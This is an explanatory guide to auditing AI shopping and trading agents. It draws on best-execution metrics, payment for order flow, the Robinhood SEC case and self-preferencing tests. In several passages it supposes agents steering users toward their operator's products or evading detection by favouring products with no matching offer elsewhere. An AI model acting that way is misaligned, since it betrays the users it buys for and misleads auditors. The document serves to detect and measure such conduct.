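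Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but the court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

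Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see users' passwords. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well.

The August ruling is only partly reassuring for auditors. The person who opens a test account is the user and has usually agreed to the retailer's terms, which may forbid automated browsing. Even if the retailer never sues, it may close the account. Harpenau and colleagues note that some courts have sided with auditors who broke a site's terms, but that the law remains uncertain. Volunteers who shop by hand and send in screenshots, as in the Instacart investigation, face less of this risk.

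A block can also distort the audit's results. Suppose Amazon sells a lamp for €30 but blocks Muse, which buys the same lamp elsewhere for €34. The user has lost €4, but Amazon's block explains the loss even if nobody paid Meta. The auditor should record every shop that blocked the agent and calculate the loss with and without those shops' offers.

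## Score trades against the market at the moment of the order

Share trades are easier to audit than shop purchases because US exchanges continuously publish the prices at which investors can buy and sell. Brokers have a duty of best execution, which means seeking the most favourable terms reasonably available for a customer's order. The methods for monitoring this duty apply directly to investing agents and partly to shopping agents. They test how well the broker or agent carried out an order, not whether the user should have owned the shares.

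### Compare the price with the quote

The bid is the highest price any buyer is offering for a share, and the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept. The national best bid and offer (NBBO) is the highest bid and the lowest ask across all US exchanges. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy 100 shares when the midpoint between the bid and ask is $19.95. A few minutes later, the agent buys them at $20.03, when the NBBO is $20.00 to $20.04.

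| Measure | Formula for a purchase | This order |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | (bid + ask) / 2 | $20.02 |
| Quoted spread | ask − bid | $0.04 |
| Price improvement | ask − price paid | $0.01 a share, or 25% of the spread |
| Effective spread | 2 × (price paid − midpoint) | $0.02 |
| Effective over quoted spread (E/Q) | effective spread / quoted spread | 0.5 |
| Implementation shortfall | shares bought × (price paid − midpoint at the request) + shares not bought × (later price − midpoint at the request) + fees | $8 |

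For a sale, price improvement is the price received minus the bid, and the effective spread is twice the difference between the midpoint and the price received. The difference is doubled because an investor pays it when buying and again when selling. An E/Q of 0 means the user traded at the midpoint, and an E/Q of 1 means they got no price improvement.

The trade cost the user $1 relative to the midpoint, which is the usual estimate of what a share is worth at the moment of the order. The broker could still truthfully report that it saved the user $1, because the user paid a cent a share less than the ask. Brokers tend to advertise the saving. Robinhood (2026), for example, cites a study it commissioned that credits it with over $8 billion in price improvement for its customers. In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Huang and Schwarz (2026) compare such figures to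 a receipt that shows the discount from the list price but not the amount paid.

The NBBO is also easy to beat because it usually leaves out offers of fewer than 100 shares. Acadian's *Enhanced competition for retail orders promotes transparency, better prices* explains that a broker can therefore appear to improve on the market while ignoring a better offer. If someone on an exchange was selling 99 shares at $20.02, the agent could have saved the user 98 cents by buying those and one more at $20.04.

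Implementation shortfall measures costs from the moment the user makes the request. Of the $8 shortfall, $7 comes from the rise in the midpoint before the agent traded and $1 from the trade itself. A single loss from delay could be bad luck, since the price might as easily have fallen. But if users tend to react to news, prices will often move against them while they wait, and a slow agent will cost them money on average. The formula also counts shares the agent failed to buy. Otherwise, an agent could score well by trading only when it gets a good price and leaving its users' other orders unfilled.

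This split helps show who is responsible. When Claude trades through a Robinhood account, Claude decides when to place the order and Robinhood decides where to send it, so the $7 would count against Claude and the $1 against Robinhood.

### Payment for order flow

Most US retail brokers send customers' orders to wholesalers, trading firms that usually fill the orders themselves instead of passing them to an exchange. A wholesaler profits by selling a little below the ask and buying a little above the bid. This is safer with ordinary investors than with professionals, who may know that the price is about to move. Wholesalers therefore compete for ordinary investors' orders, which they can do by giving customers a better price than the quoted one (price improvement) or by paying brokers for the orders (payment for order flow).

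The broker chooses the wholesaler and negotiates the terms, so it can accept worse prices for its customers in return for larger payments to itself. These payments also give the broker a reason to encourage trading, especially in options, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price by a certain date. *Payment for Order Flow*, a 2023 paper published by Wharton, proposes a cap on the payments, partly because they differ so much between stocks and options. Execution measures would not reveal that an agent trades too often, because each unnecessary trade might get a good price.

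### Identical orders at several brokers

*The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades* (Schwarz, Barber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether brokers obtain different prices by placing the same orders at several brokers at once. The researchers opened six accounts at five brokers and placed 85,000 market orders worth $16 million between December 2021 and June 2022. (A market order is an order to trade immediately at the best price available.) They selected 128 stocks to cover a range of prices, company sizes, volatility and liquidity, plus some popular ones. Most orders were for about $100. They sold the shares about half an hour after buying them, and randomised which broker received its order first.

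Schwarz and colleagues calculated the round-trip cost by subtracting the return on their trades from the change in the midpoint over the same half hour. If the midpoint rose by 1% and they earned 0.7%, trading cost them 0.3%. The table, from their conference slides, leaves out commissions, which only Interactive Brokers Pro charged.

| Account | Payment for order flow (cents per share) | Price improvement (share of spread) | Round-trip cost |
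|---|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 0.099 | 47.2% | 0.07% |
| E*Trade | 0.180 | 36.1% | 0.20% |
| Fidelity | 0 | 35.8% | 0.23% |
| Robinhood | 0.215 | 26.8% | 0.31% |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | not available | 19.5% | 0.44% |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | 0 | 18.8% | 0.46% |

Every account beat the NBBO on average, but trading in the most expensive one cost more than six times as much as in the cheapest. On a $100 round trip, the difference is 39 cents, which a customer would never notice. The difference is probably smaller on a typical order, because the sample included many rarely traded stocks with wide spreads. But according to WashU Olin's *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing of stock trades* (2022), each hundredth of a percentage point would cost the five brokers' customers $2.8 billion a year.

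Payment for order flow does not explain the differences. Brokers received payments for orders from the account with the best prices but not for orders from the one with the worst. Among TD Ameritrade, E*Trade and Robinhood, higher payments went with worse prices, but the payments differed by far too little to explain the gap in prices. Robinhood received about 0.12 cents more per share than TD Ameritrade, while its customers got 3.4 cents less price improvement. But six accounts are too few to rule out a small effect.

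Wholesalers gave different brokers different prices for identical trades. When the researchers compared parallel orders at TD Ameritrade and Robinhood, TD Ameritrade's orders received more price improvement, by 22.5% of the spread, whether the two orders went to the same wholesaler or to different ones. The brokers' choice of wholesaler therefore does not explain the differences either.

One possible reason is that some brokers' customers are less profitable to trade with, because they are better informed or tend to buy the same shares at once. Schwarz and colleagues found suggestive evidence for this in their own trades, where price improvement varied about as much with the balance of other investors' buying and selling as it did between brokers. This matters for auditing agents because wholesalers may offer worse prices to thousands of users whose agents run on the same model and buy the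 same share at the same moment, even without paying anyone to steer them.

The ranking also depends on the type of order. For orders of less than one share, Robinhood's price improvement was 43.6% of the spread and Fidelity's was 13.9%, although Fidelity ranks higher in the table. An auditor should therefore test orders of the size and type that the agent's users place.

### Does payment make prices worse?

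Levy (2022), in *Price Improvement and Payment for Order Flow*, compared brokers' prices with those of orders sent straight to the market without a wholesaler. In this trial of about 1,000 trades, a computer picked stocks, times and brokers at random. The direct orders also beat the NBBO by a significant margin, so customers could have had some of their price improvement without a wholesaler. Measured against the direct orders, TD Ameritrade gave its customers a larger benefit than Robinhood did.

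Both experiments randomised orders but not payment, so they can show which broker obtained better prices but not whether payment affected those prices. Brokers that accept payment may differ from the others in many other ways, including their customers.

The evidence against payment for order flow is stronger for options than for stocks. In *Payment for Order Flow And Asset Choice*, Ernst and Spatt (2022) used the fact that exchanges assign particular trading firms to particular options. They found that retail traders got worse prices from the assigned firms that paid for order flow, while in stocks, where the payments are small, retail trades received meaningful price improvement.

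Huang and Schwarz placed about 7,000 options orders at six brokers in 2024. Vanguard accepted no payment for order flow and got price improvement of 51.5% of the spread, while Robinhood received 65.8 cents per contract and got 7.2%. Robinhood puts its own figure at 9.3% for the same options, which would still be the lowest. Across the brokers, the correlation between payment and price improvement was −0.91. Chance alone would produce a correlation this strong only about 1% of the time, but something other than payment could still explain it.

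Prices can also be poor because a broker isn't paying attention. *Who Is Minding the Store?* (Huang, Jorion and colleagues, 2024) used 150,000 trades and found that some wholesalers were persistently more expensive than others for the same broker, but that many brokers hardly changed where they sent orders. An earlier version of the paper estimated that choosing wholesalers by past performance would have cut trading costs by 34%. Choosing by past performance is a fair baseline for an agent too, because it uses only information available before the order.

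### Robinhood's free trades

The SEC's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020) is the best-documented case of a broker accepting worse prices for its customers in exchange for payment to itself. Robinhood paid a $65 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

When Robinhood negotiated with wholesalers in 2016, some warned that higher payments to Robinhood would leave less money for price improvement for its customers. At least one explained that, with large brokers, 80 cents of every dollar a wholesaler gave up typically went to the customer as price improvement and 20 cents went to the broker as payment. Robinhood agreed to roughly the opposite split. In 2017, Robinhood stopped sending orders to one wholesaler that would no longer pay its unusually high rate.

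That same year, Robinhood introduced software that sent each order to the wholesaler with the most price improvement in that stock over the previous 30 days. An auditor who checked only how the software chose among wholesalers would have found nothing wrong, because the harm came from the terms Robinhood had set for all of them. Similarly, a shopping agent might always pick the cheapest of its partner shops, while every partner charges more to cover the commission. To detect this, the auditor needs prices from outside the operator's network.

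Robinhood charged no commission, while its competitors charged about $5 per order. Robinhood's own analysis in March 2019 found that, for most orders of more than 100 shares, customers would have been better off using a competitor despite the commission. On orders of more than 500 shares, customers lost an average of over $15 in price improvement, so they were still more than $10 worse off after saving the $5.

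The SEC put the total loss between October 2016 and June 2019 at $34.1 million after subtracting the commissions that customers had saved. To share out the penalty, it proposed a similar calculation for each order, described by Shome (2021), in *US SEC Publishes Plan to Distribute $65 Million Robinhood Penalty*:

harm = competitors' price improvement − Robinhood's price improvement − competitors' commission

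A customer who lost $15 in price improvement would have been $10 worse off overall, while one who lost $1 on a small order would have been $4 better off. The $34.1 million covers only "certain" orders, apparently those with a loss after subtracting the fees saved, so it does not show whether Robinhood's customers as a whole gained or lost. An auditor should report the loss before and after subtracting any fees the agent saves its users. The first figure measures how well the agent buys, and the second helps users decide whether to keep using it.

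A later class action used a much narrower benchmark. According to ClassAction.org's *$2M Robinhood Settlement Ends Lawsuit Over Backdoor Trading Fees*, the settlement covers customers whose orders between September 2016 and September 2018 got a price worse than the NBBO. Under that definition, a customer who got exactly the NBBO has no claim, even if every competitor would have given them a better price.

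### What US brokers must check and publish

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the SEC oversees, regulates US brokers. Its Rule 5310 requires them to use reasonable diligence to find the best market, so that the customer's price is as favourable as possible under prevailing conditions. They must also review the quality of their executions at least every quarter. If they find material differences between the markets where they could send orders, they must change their routing or justify keeping it. Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance* reports an $850,000 settlement with a broker accused of failing to review its executions properly.

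The rule gives brokers wide discretion, however. When Huang and Schwarz asked a FINRA employee how six brokers could all comply while obtaining six different prices, the employee answered that every broker could "build their own mousetrap" for evaluating execution. In December 2022 the SEC proposed its own best-execution rule, Regulation Best Execution, but withdrew it in June 2025.

Two disclosure rules are more useful to an outside auditor. SEC Rule 606 makes brokers publish quarterly reports on where they send orders and what payment they receive. Customers can also ask where their broker sent their orders over the previous six months, according to Fidelity's *SEC Rule 606*. Schwarz and colleagues used this right to compare orders sent to the same wholesaler.

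SEC Rule 605 requires monthly reports on execution quality. It originally applied to wholesalers, exchanges and other places that execute orders. Their reports averaged results across all brokers, which hid the differences that Schwarz and colleagues later found. In 2024, the SEC extended the rule to brokers with at least 100,000 customer accounts and added a short summary report. The SEC's *Order Granting Limited Exemptions Pursuant to Rule 605(b) of Regulation NMS* (2026) moved the compliance date from December 14, 2025, to August 1, 2026. An auditor with records from an agent's users can compare the users' E/Q with the broker's published figures for similar orders. There is no equivalent report for options, where the differences are largest.

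The NBBO may become a weaker benchmark. SEC Rule 611, the trade-through rule, protects investors from trades at prices worse than the NBBO. The SEC proposed abolishing the rule in June 2026 (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule*), and critics urged the agency not to degrade the NBBO (Basar 2026, *SEC Urged Not to Degrade NBBO*). Traders have less reason to publish their best prices if others can ignore those prices. Huang and Schwarz also warn that Rule 611 is the only clear, measurable standard for the price a customer gets.

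### Build a quote for shopping

For a shop purchase, the closest thing to the NBBO is the lowest delivered price of the same item from any eligible seller at the same minute. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular coffee machine, new and delivered within three days. The agent buys it from shop E, and the auditor records these offers at that moment:

| Shop | Price | Delivery | Total | Eligible? |
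|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €189 | €12 | €201 | Yes |
| B | €199 | free | €199 | Yes |
| C | €179 | €5 | €184 | No, refurbished |
| D | €185 | €6 | €191 | No, sold out at checkout |
| E | €209 | free | €209 | Yes |

The best eligible offer is €199, so the user lost €10, or 5%. An auditor who overlooked the condition of C's machine would have put the loss at €25. Shop E might also display a crossed-out price of €249, which would let the operator advertise a saving of €40. Like price improvement over the NBBO, that saving is measured against a benchmark that is easy to beat.

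The auditor should write down the eligibility rules before looking at any prices. A seller is eligible if it offers the exact model in the condition the user wants, can deliver to the user's address in time, has acceptable return terms and will sell to this user. If the agent pays less than the best offer on the auditor's list, perhaps by using a voucher, the list was incomplete.

The auditor can also measure the cost of delay. If a user tells an agent to buy headphones once they are 30% off, the auditor compares the price the agent paid with the price when the discount reached 30%. An agent that waits until the next day and pays full price has cost the user the whole discount, even if no other shop was cheaper by then.

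The design Schwarz and colleagues used also works for shopping. The auditor could ask several agents to buy the same coffee machine at the same time, in random order. Naming the exact model removes differences in taste, so any difference in the total paid must come from the choice of seller, the delivery option or the price the seller showed that agent.

Shop purchases can't be scored in quite the same way as share trades. Shops don't normally buy their products back, so there is no bid, midpoint or spread, and the auditor can measure only how far the price the agent paid was above the best offer. A shop's displayed price is also less reliable than an exchange's quote. Shop D still advertised its machine after selling the last one, and the auditor discovered this only by trying to check out.

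No one publishes a consolidated quote for coffee machines, so the auditor has to choose which shops to check. A price comparison site is a poor substitute because, like Trivago, it may leave out sellers that pay it too little. Prices can also differ between customers, as they did on Instacart. Shopping agents do not have to publish anything like a Rule 606 report, so the auditor may not know which sellers paid the operator.

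The biggest difference from share trading is that many products have no exact match. Suppose an auditor finds matching offers for 400 of an agent's 1,000 purchases, with an average loss of €2 per purchase. The auditor has established a loss of €800 but knows nothing about the other 600 purchases. Those may well be worse, because an operator that wanted to avoid detection could favour products that only one shop sells. The auditor should therefore report the share of purchases with a match alongside the loss, and use other methods for the rest.

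## Test existing records for favouritism

Many of an agent's purchases have no exact match in another shop, and the auditor often cannot rerun them with the commission switched off. But the auditor may still have a record of what the agent chose and what happened afterwards. Economists have used records like these to test whether platforms such as Amazon favour their own products over those of rivals.

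*A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2024) compares two tests for whether a platform favours its own products. The conditioning test checks whether the platform gives its own products better positions than other products with the same observed characteristics. The outcome test checks whether the platform's products sell worse than others in the same position.

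### The two regressions

Both tests use regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result while holding the others fixed. In the conditioning test, the result is the product's position, counted from the top of the page:

position = a + b × characteristics + c × price + d × own + error

"Own" is 1 if the product belongs to the platform and 0 otherwise. The characteristics might include the product's rating and delivery time. If d is −3, the platform's products appear three places nearer the top than other products with the same price and recorded characteristics.

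In the outcome test, the result is how well the product sells:

log(sales) = m(position) + f × log(price) + g × own + error

The term m(position) is a separate constant for each position, so the test compares only products in the same position. If g is negative, the platform's own products sell less than others in the same position at the same price. Suppose products in fifth place usually sell 100 units a day, but the platform's own product sells only 60 there. A platform that ranked products only by what shoppers wanted would have put it lower.

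Unmeasured quality can bias the conditioning test. Suppose a shop's own charging cable and a rival's both cost €9 and have 4.5 stars, but the shop's cable lasts twice as long. More shoppers want it, so the shop places it higher. Because the regression has no variable for durability, the whole difference in placement is counted as favouritism. Conversely, if the shop's cable breaks sooner and the shop still places it level with the rival's, the test doesn't detect the favouritism.

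The outcome test does not need a measure of durability, because sales already reflect how much shoppers want each cable. However, it requires sales figures, which outsiders rarely have, and assumes that a better position raises sales by the same proportion for both kinds of product.

### How often each test is right

Reimers and Waldfogel simulated a platform with a known bias. Two features of each product predicted its sales. The platform saw both, but the tester saw only one. The researchers varied the bias and how much better or worse the platform's own products were on the hidden feature. The conditioning test gave the right answer in 78% of cases and the outcome test in 98%.

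The outcome test's few errors were failures to detect a small bias. The conditioning test made worse mistakes. When the true bias was small, it found a statistically significant bias in the wrong direction 28.6% of the time. When there was no bias, it correctly found none only 13% of the time. The platform's products had an average position of 14 in one simulation because the platform strongly favoured them, and in another because they were better on the hidden feature, and the tester had no way to distinguish the two.

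These figures depend on the cases simulated, many of which had a strong link between ownership and hidden quality. When the tester could see both features, the conditioning test detected bias every time it was present. The simulation also suited the outcome test, because the platform ranked products by their expected sales plus any bias, as the test assumes. An auditor shouldn't expect to be right 98% of the time with real data.

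Reimers and Waldfogel then applied both tests to records from three real platforms:

| Records | Conditioning test | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own e-books on its Kindle Daily Deal page, 2022 | Positions 24% nearer the top than similar books | 50% fewer sales than other books in the same position |
| Chain hotels on Expedia, 2013 | About 0.6 places too low | About 2 places too low |
| Songs from major record labels on Spotify's New Music Friday lists, 2017 | 1.2 places too high | About 4 places too low |

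Both tests suggest that Amazon favoured its own e-books, but the estimated size of the advantage differs. The conditioning test, in a version that measures the effect in list positions, put the advantage at about five places. A fuller model of what buyers wanted put it at nearly 24. Amazon's books had an average position of 17.5 on a list of about 50, but under that model they belonged at 41.1. The sales figures are a weak point because the researchers had to use estimates based on Amazon's bestseller rankings. Those rankings may not count borrowed and purchased books in the same way, and nearly all of Amazon's own books were available to borrow.

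Expedia owns no hotels, so the researchers tested how it treated chains. Both tests found a slight bias against them.

The two tests give opposite results on Spotify. The major labels owned large stakes in the company, so favouritism was a reasonable suspicion, and the conditioning test seems to confirm it. But major-label songs got over 40% more streams than other songs at the same position, which suggests that Spotify placed them too low.

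Marketing could have misled both tests. If the labels' advertising made their songs more popular, Spotify may have had good reason to place them higher than their recorded characteristics would justify. People who hear a song on the radio may also stream it wherever it appears on the playlist, but the outcome test requires sales or streams that result from the recommendation, as Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2024) point out in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*. An auditor who had run only one test on the Spotify data would have reported a clear result without knowing that the other test contradicted it.

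### Averages and marginal cases

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test in 1957 to detect discrimination in lending. A bank that approves fewer loans for a minority may be prejudiced, or the applicants may be less able to repay. The test compares repayment rates among the loans the bank approved. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably demanded more of them before lending.

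But discrimination concerns the marginal case, the weakest applicant from each group whom the bank would still accept, and repayment records show only the average. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates the problem with police searches. Suppose some white drivers have a 75% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 1% chance, while some black drivers have a 50% chance and the rest have a 1% chance. The police search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. The outcome test would suggest that they search black drivers on weaker evidence, even though they apply the same standard to everyone.

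Simoiu and colleagues instead estimate each group's standard directly, along with how the chances vary within the group. Their threshold test requires assumptions about the shape of that variation, because different combinations of standards and chances can produce the same records.

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) offers a simpler remedy, which is to compare both approval rates and repayment rates. It proves that, under one assumption, a bank must be holding a group to a higher standard if it approves that group less often and the group repays more often. A single standard would give a more creditworthy group a higher approval rate and a less creditworthy group a lower repayment rate. In either case, one of the two observed rates rules out a single standard.

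The assumption is that the group's share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of repayment increases. This was approximately true in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police searches, but it can fail when one group varies much more than the other. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a bank applies the same standard to both groups. It approves 50% of the first group and 38% of the second, and their repayment rates are 62% and 67%. The second group's lower approval rate and higher repayment rate both wrongly suggest that the bank discriminates against it.

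This problem is less serious for rankings than for loans. Two products ranked fifth have met roughly the same standard, so comparing their sales is close to comparing marginal cases. An agent that buys one product and rejects the rest is more like the bank, because the average over its purchases mixes easy decisions with close calls.

### Does Amazon favour its own brands?

Researchers have reached different conclusions about Amazon's search results. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record 3,019 searches by 184 American shoppers. Within the same search, Amazon's brands appeared 6.2 places higher than other products. The advantage was 3.8 places after the researchers adjusted for price, ratings, delivery and how well the product matched the search. Sponsored products had an advantage of about 6.6 places.

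This was a conditioning test, so unmeasured quality could explain the remaining 3.8 places. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see how often shoppers clicked on or bought each product, and those rates might justify the higher positions.

Jürgensmeier and Skiera found almost no favouritism in more than a million daily records from Amazon's German, French and British sites in 2020 and 2021. They measured how visible each product was across a million common searches. One of their studies followed products offered by both Amazon and other sellers, and compared each product's visibility on days when Amazon was the default seller with its visibility on days when another company was. Because this compared each product with itself, differences in quality between products could not bias the comparison.

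Products were significantly more visible under Amazon in only one of eight samples, French bestsellers, where the advantage was 4.9%. Eight independent tests of an unbiased platform would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. When the researchers combined the bestsellers from all three countries, the estimated advantage was 1.6%, with a 95% interval from about −4% to 8%. This rules out a large bias among bestsellers, but the estimates from some of the smaller samples are very imprecise. For batteries, the interval runs from about −11% to 73%.

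The other study compared products from the Amazon Basics brand with similar products that only one outside seller offered. Amazon's products were 46% to 50% less visible than their characteristics seemed to warrant. Jürgensmeier and Skiera suggest that Amazon may have been avoiding the appearance of favouritism. But the study counted only unpaid search results, and Amazon Basics products were 2.9 times as visible as their rivals in sponsored results. A platform can favour its own products by giving them advertising space, so an auditor should count both kinds of result.

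The choice of controls may also affect the result. Jürgensmeier and Skiera adjusted for each product's sales and number of reviews, and Amazon Basics products had about 4.5 times as many reviews as their rivals. If Amazon's earlier favouritism had helped its products gain those sales and reviews, adjusting for them would hide some of the bias. The researchers also found no favouritism in an outcome test, but that test used the same sales rankings. An auditor of a shopping agent faces the same difficulty, since a product may be popular partly because the agent has been buying it for its users.

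### Favouritism and harm need separate tests

Even if Amazon favours its own brands, shoppers may not be worse off. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) reports an experiment on this, in which a browser extension hid Amazon's brands from some shoppers. About 1,500 people chose products in six categories, and one in three received something they had chosen.

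Shoppers who could not see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices, ratings and delivery but fewer reviews (about 19,000 on average, compared with 28,000). They did not search for longer, and they were about as satisfied with what they received, though only 158 people answered the question about satisfaction.

The researchers then used the choices to model what shoppers wanted and to estimate consumer surplus, the value shoppers get from a purchase beyond what they pay. In the model, removing Amazon's brands reduced this surplus by 5.5%, or 18 cents per search.

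They also used the model to simulate moving Amazon's brands down the page. In the new data, these brands appeared about four places higher than similar products, and moving them down four places reduced consumer surplus by 0.33%. About half of that advantage seemed to reflect appeal that the recorded characteristics had missed. Moving the brands down only the other two places also left shoppers slightly worse off. Some shoppers strongly preferred Amazon's brands and benefited from finding them near the top.

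This is reasonable evidence that removing a modest bias would not have helped these shoppers much. It is weaker than a direct experiment, because the researchers never moved the products down for real shoppers. They also had to set the model's average price sensitivity to match the profit margins that Amazon sellers reported, and they did not model how rival sellers might change their products over time. According to the paper's disclosure, Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, after completing the research.

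Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that Amazon's bias on its Kindle page reduced consumer surplus by 3.3%. They describe the figure as an illustration of their method because of problems with the sales data. The bias they estimated on that page was also much larger than the bias in Amazon's search results.

Users can also lose in ways that a test for favouritism would miss. Reimers and Waldfogel found almost no bias for or against chains on Expedia, but even an unbiased version of its ranking gave travellers only 97.6% of the consumer surplus that the best possible order would have. Expedia had apparently given some weight to hotels' revenue and placed expensive hotels higher than travellers would have liked.

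A positive result from either test is therefore not enough to show steering, and the auditor has to estimate the cost to users separately.

### When an agent may prefer its operator's products

An auditor can apply the same tests to an agent by replacing the product's position with the agent's choice. But an agent sometimes has a good reason to choose its operator's product. If the operator's delivery service is more reliable, an agent loyal to its user should take that into account.

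Haupt, in *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, proposes a definition that allows for this. Whether a product is affiliated with the operator may affect the agent's choice only through a calibrated prediction of the product's value to the user. A prediction is calibrated if it is right on average. For example, users should keep 90% of the products that the agent gives a 90% chance of being kept. In symbols, for the same predicted value and the same competing offers:

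P(agent chooses it | affiliated) = P(agent chooses it | not affiliated)

Reliable delivery can raise the agent's prediction for the operator's product, but the agent must not add a bonus because the product is the operator's. Under the definition, an agent fails if it shows favouritism at any step of a purchase, including earlier steps such as choosing which shops to consider and which pages to open.

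Haupt also describes how an operator could demonstrate that it meets the definition:

1. The operator checks which product features are closely linked to affiliation, such as "ships from our warehouse". The agent may use these features to predict value but not to choose between products with the same predicted value.
2. The operator randomises the ranking for a small share of traffic, perhaps 0.01%, and uses the results to make and check its predictions.
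3. The operator publishes its rule for turning predictions into choices and shows that the rule fits all its records.

Randomisation matters because ordinary records can contain the bias the auditor is looking for. An agent that has always praised the operator's headphones will have records showing that users like them, and predictions based on those records will look accurate. In the randomised share, the headphones get no special treatment. If the agent predicts that users will keep 92% of the headphones but they keep only 88%, the operator has overstated their value, even if the agent follows its published rule exactly.

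The main drawback is that only the operator can run this procedure. A share of 0.01% may also be too small. An agent that makes 10 million purchases a month would randomise 1,000 of them. Suppose half of these are affiliated products with a true return rate of 12%, and half are other products with a rate of 8%. The auditor would detect the difference only slightly more than half the time. Random purchases can also give users worse products, so an operator might randomise only between options with nearly the same predicted value.

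### When the agent makes the purchase

Haupt allows clicks or purchases as the measure of value. This makes sense when shoppers choose from a ranked list, because a purchase shows what they wanted. But when the agent does the buying, every product it chooses becomes a purchase, however little the user wants it, so an operator could predict purchases perfectly and still favour its own products.

The outcome therefore has to be something the user controls, such as returning the product or later buying it again without the agent's help. The auditor should compare products with similar prices and return terms, because people return more products when returns are free. If the agent also handles returns, the auditor needs to confirm that the user made the decision.

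In an invented example, an auditor has records of 20,000 requests for headphones. Each time, the agent chose between the operator's own brand and one rival with the same price, rating and return terms. It bought the operator's brand 12,000 times and a rival 8,000 times. Users returned 12% of the operator's headphones and 8% of the rivals'.

These totals could come from a loyal agent or a biased one, although both tests suggest favouritism. The agent chose the operator's brand more often, and users returned it more often. The return rates differ by 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3.2 to 4.8, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

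To distinguish them, the auditor can look at close calls. The auditor replays each request ten times with the same offers, stopping before payment. If the agent sometimes picks one pair and sometimes the other, in roughly equal numbers, it apparently considers them about equally good. Suppose 5,000 of the requests are close calls, and the agent originally bought each kind of headphones in half of them. The table shows what the auditor might find for two agents with the same totals:

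| Purchases | Operator's brand returned | Rivals returned |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, either agent | 1,440 of 12,000 (12%) | 640 of 8,000 (8%) |
| Close calls, agent A | 300 of 2,500 (12%) | 300 of 2,500 (12%) |
| Close calls, agent B | 300 of 2,500 (12%) | 225 of 2,500 (9%) |

Agent A seems loyal. The operator's headphones are consistently mediocre, while the rivals' range from excellent to dreadful. Agent A buys a rival pair only when it expects the user to like that pair at least as much as the operator's, so the rival pairs it buys include many excellent ones that are rarely returned. These lower the rivals' average return rate, but in close calls the return rates are equal. Gaebler and Goel's combined test can fail in this situation, which may be common when an auditor compares one company's brand with everyone else's.

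Agent B treats a rival as equal to the operator's brand only when users are about 3 percentage points less likely to return the rival (95% interval 1.3 to 4.7). It favours the operator's brand more than the brand's value to users justifies. If the 2,500 users who received the operator's brand in close calls had received the rival instead, they would have returned about 75 fewer pairs.

The 75 returns are only part of the loss, because return rates don't measure overpayment or disappointing products that users keep. Even agent A could have an undetected bias of up to about 1.8 percentage points.

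## Audit the choice of funds and portfolios

An agent can get its user a good price on a fund that the user should never have bought. To catch this, the auditor has to judge what the agent chose to hold as well as how it traded. Comparing the portfolio's return with a suitable benchmark is a weak test of those choices, because over any practical period luck affects the result far more than bad advice does.

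### Why returns take too long

Suppose an agent's users earn 1 percentage point a year less than the benchmark, about what conflicted advice costs American investors according to ideas42's *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018). Their returns will also differ from the benchmark's by chance, because they hold different investments. If the standard deviation of this yearly difference, called the tracking error, is 5 percentage points, the users will still beat the benchmark in about 42% of years.

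To have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs this many years of returns:

years = ((1.96 + 0.84) × tracking error / shortfall)² = (2.8 × 5 / 1)² = 196

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80% power. Using monthly returns doesn't shorten the wait, because each month contains a twelfth of the yearly shortfall but more than a quarter of the yearly noise.

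Pooling users shortens the wait only modestly, because an agent tends to buy similar funds for everyone and the accounts do well or badly together. If 1,000 accounts deviated from the benchmark independently, ten weeks of returns would be enough. If the deviations of any two accounts have a correlation of 0.8, the 196 years needed for one account are multiplied by 0.8 + 0.2/1,000, which gives about 157 years, and even a million accounts would leave the wait at about 157 years.

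Short tests of investing agents can mislead. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) describes a two-month live contest in which language models could beat a buy-and-hold strategy. A test on two decades of data found that they could not.

### Measures that work sooner

Fees are much easier to judge, because the fund publishes them in advance. Two funds that follow the same index hold nearly the same shares, so the more expensive one is very likely to leave its investors with less. Suppose an agent puts $50,000 into a fund that charges 0.60% a year when an equivalent fund charges 0.03%:

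$50,000 × (0.60% − 0.03%) = $300 − $15 = $285 a year

The auditor can calculate this loss on the day of the purchase, and it compounds over time. If both funds grow by 6% a year before fees, the user will have about $16,300 less after 20 years.

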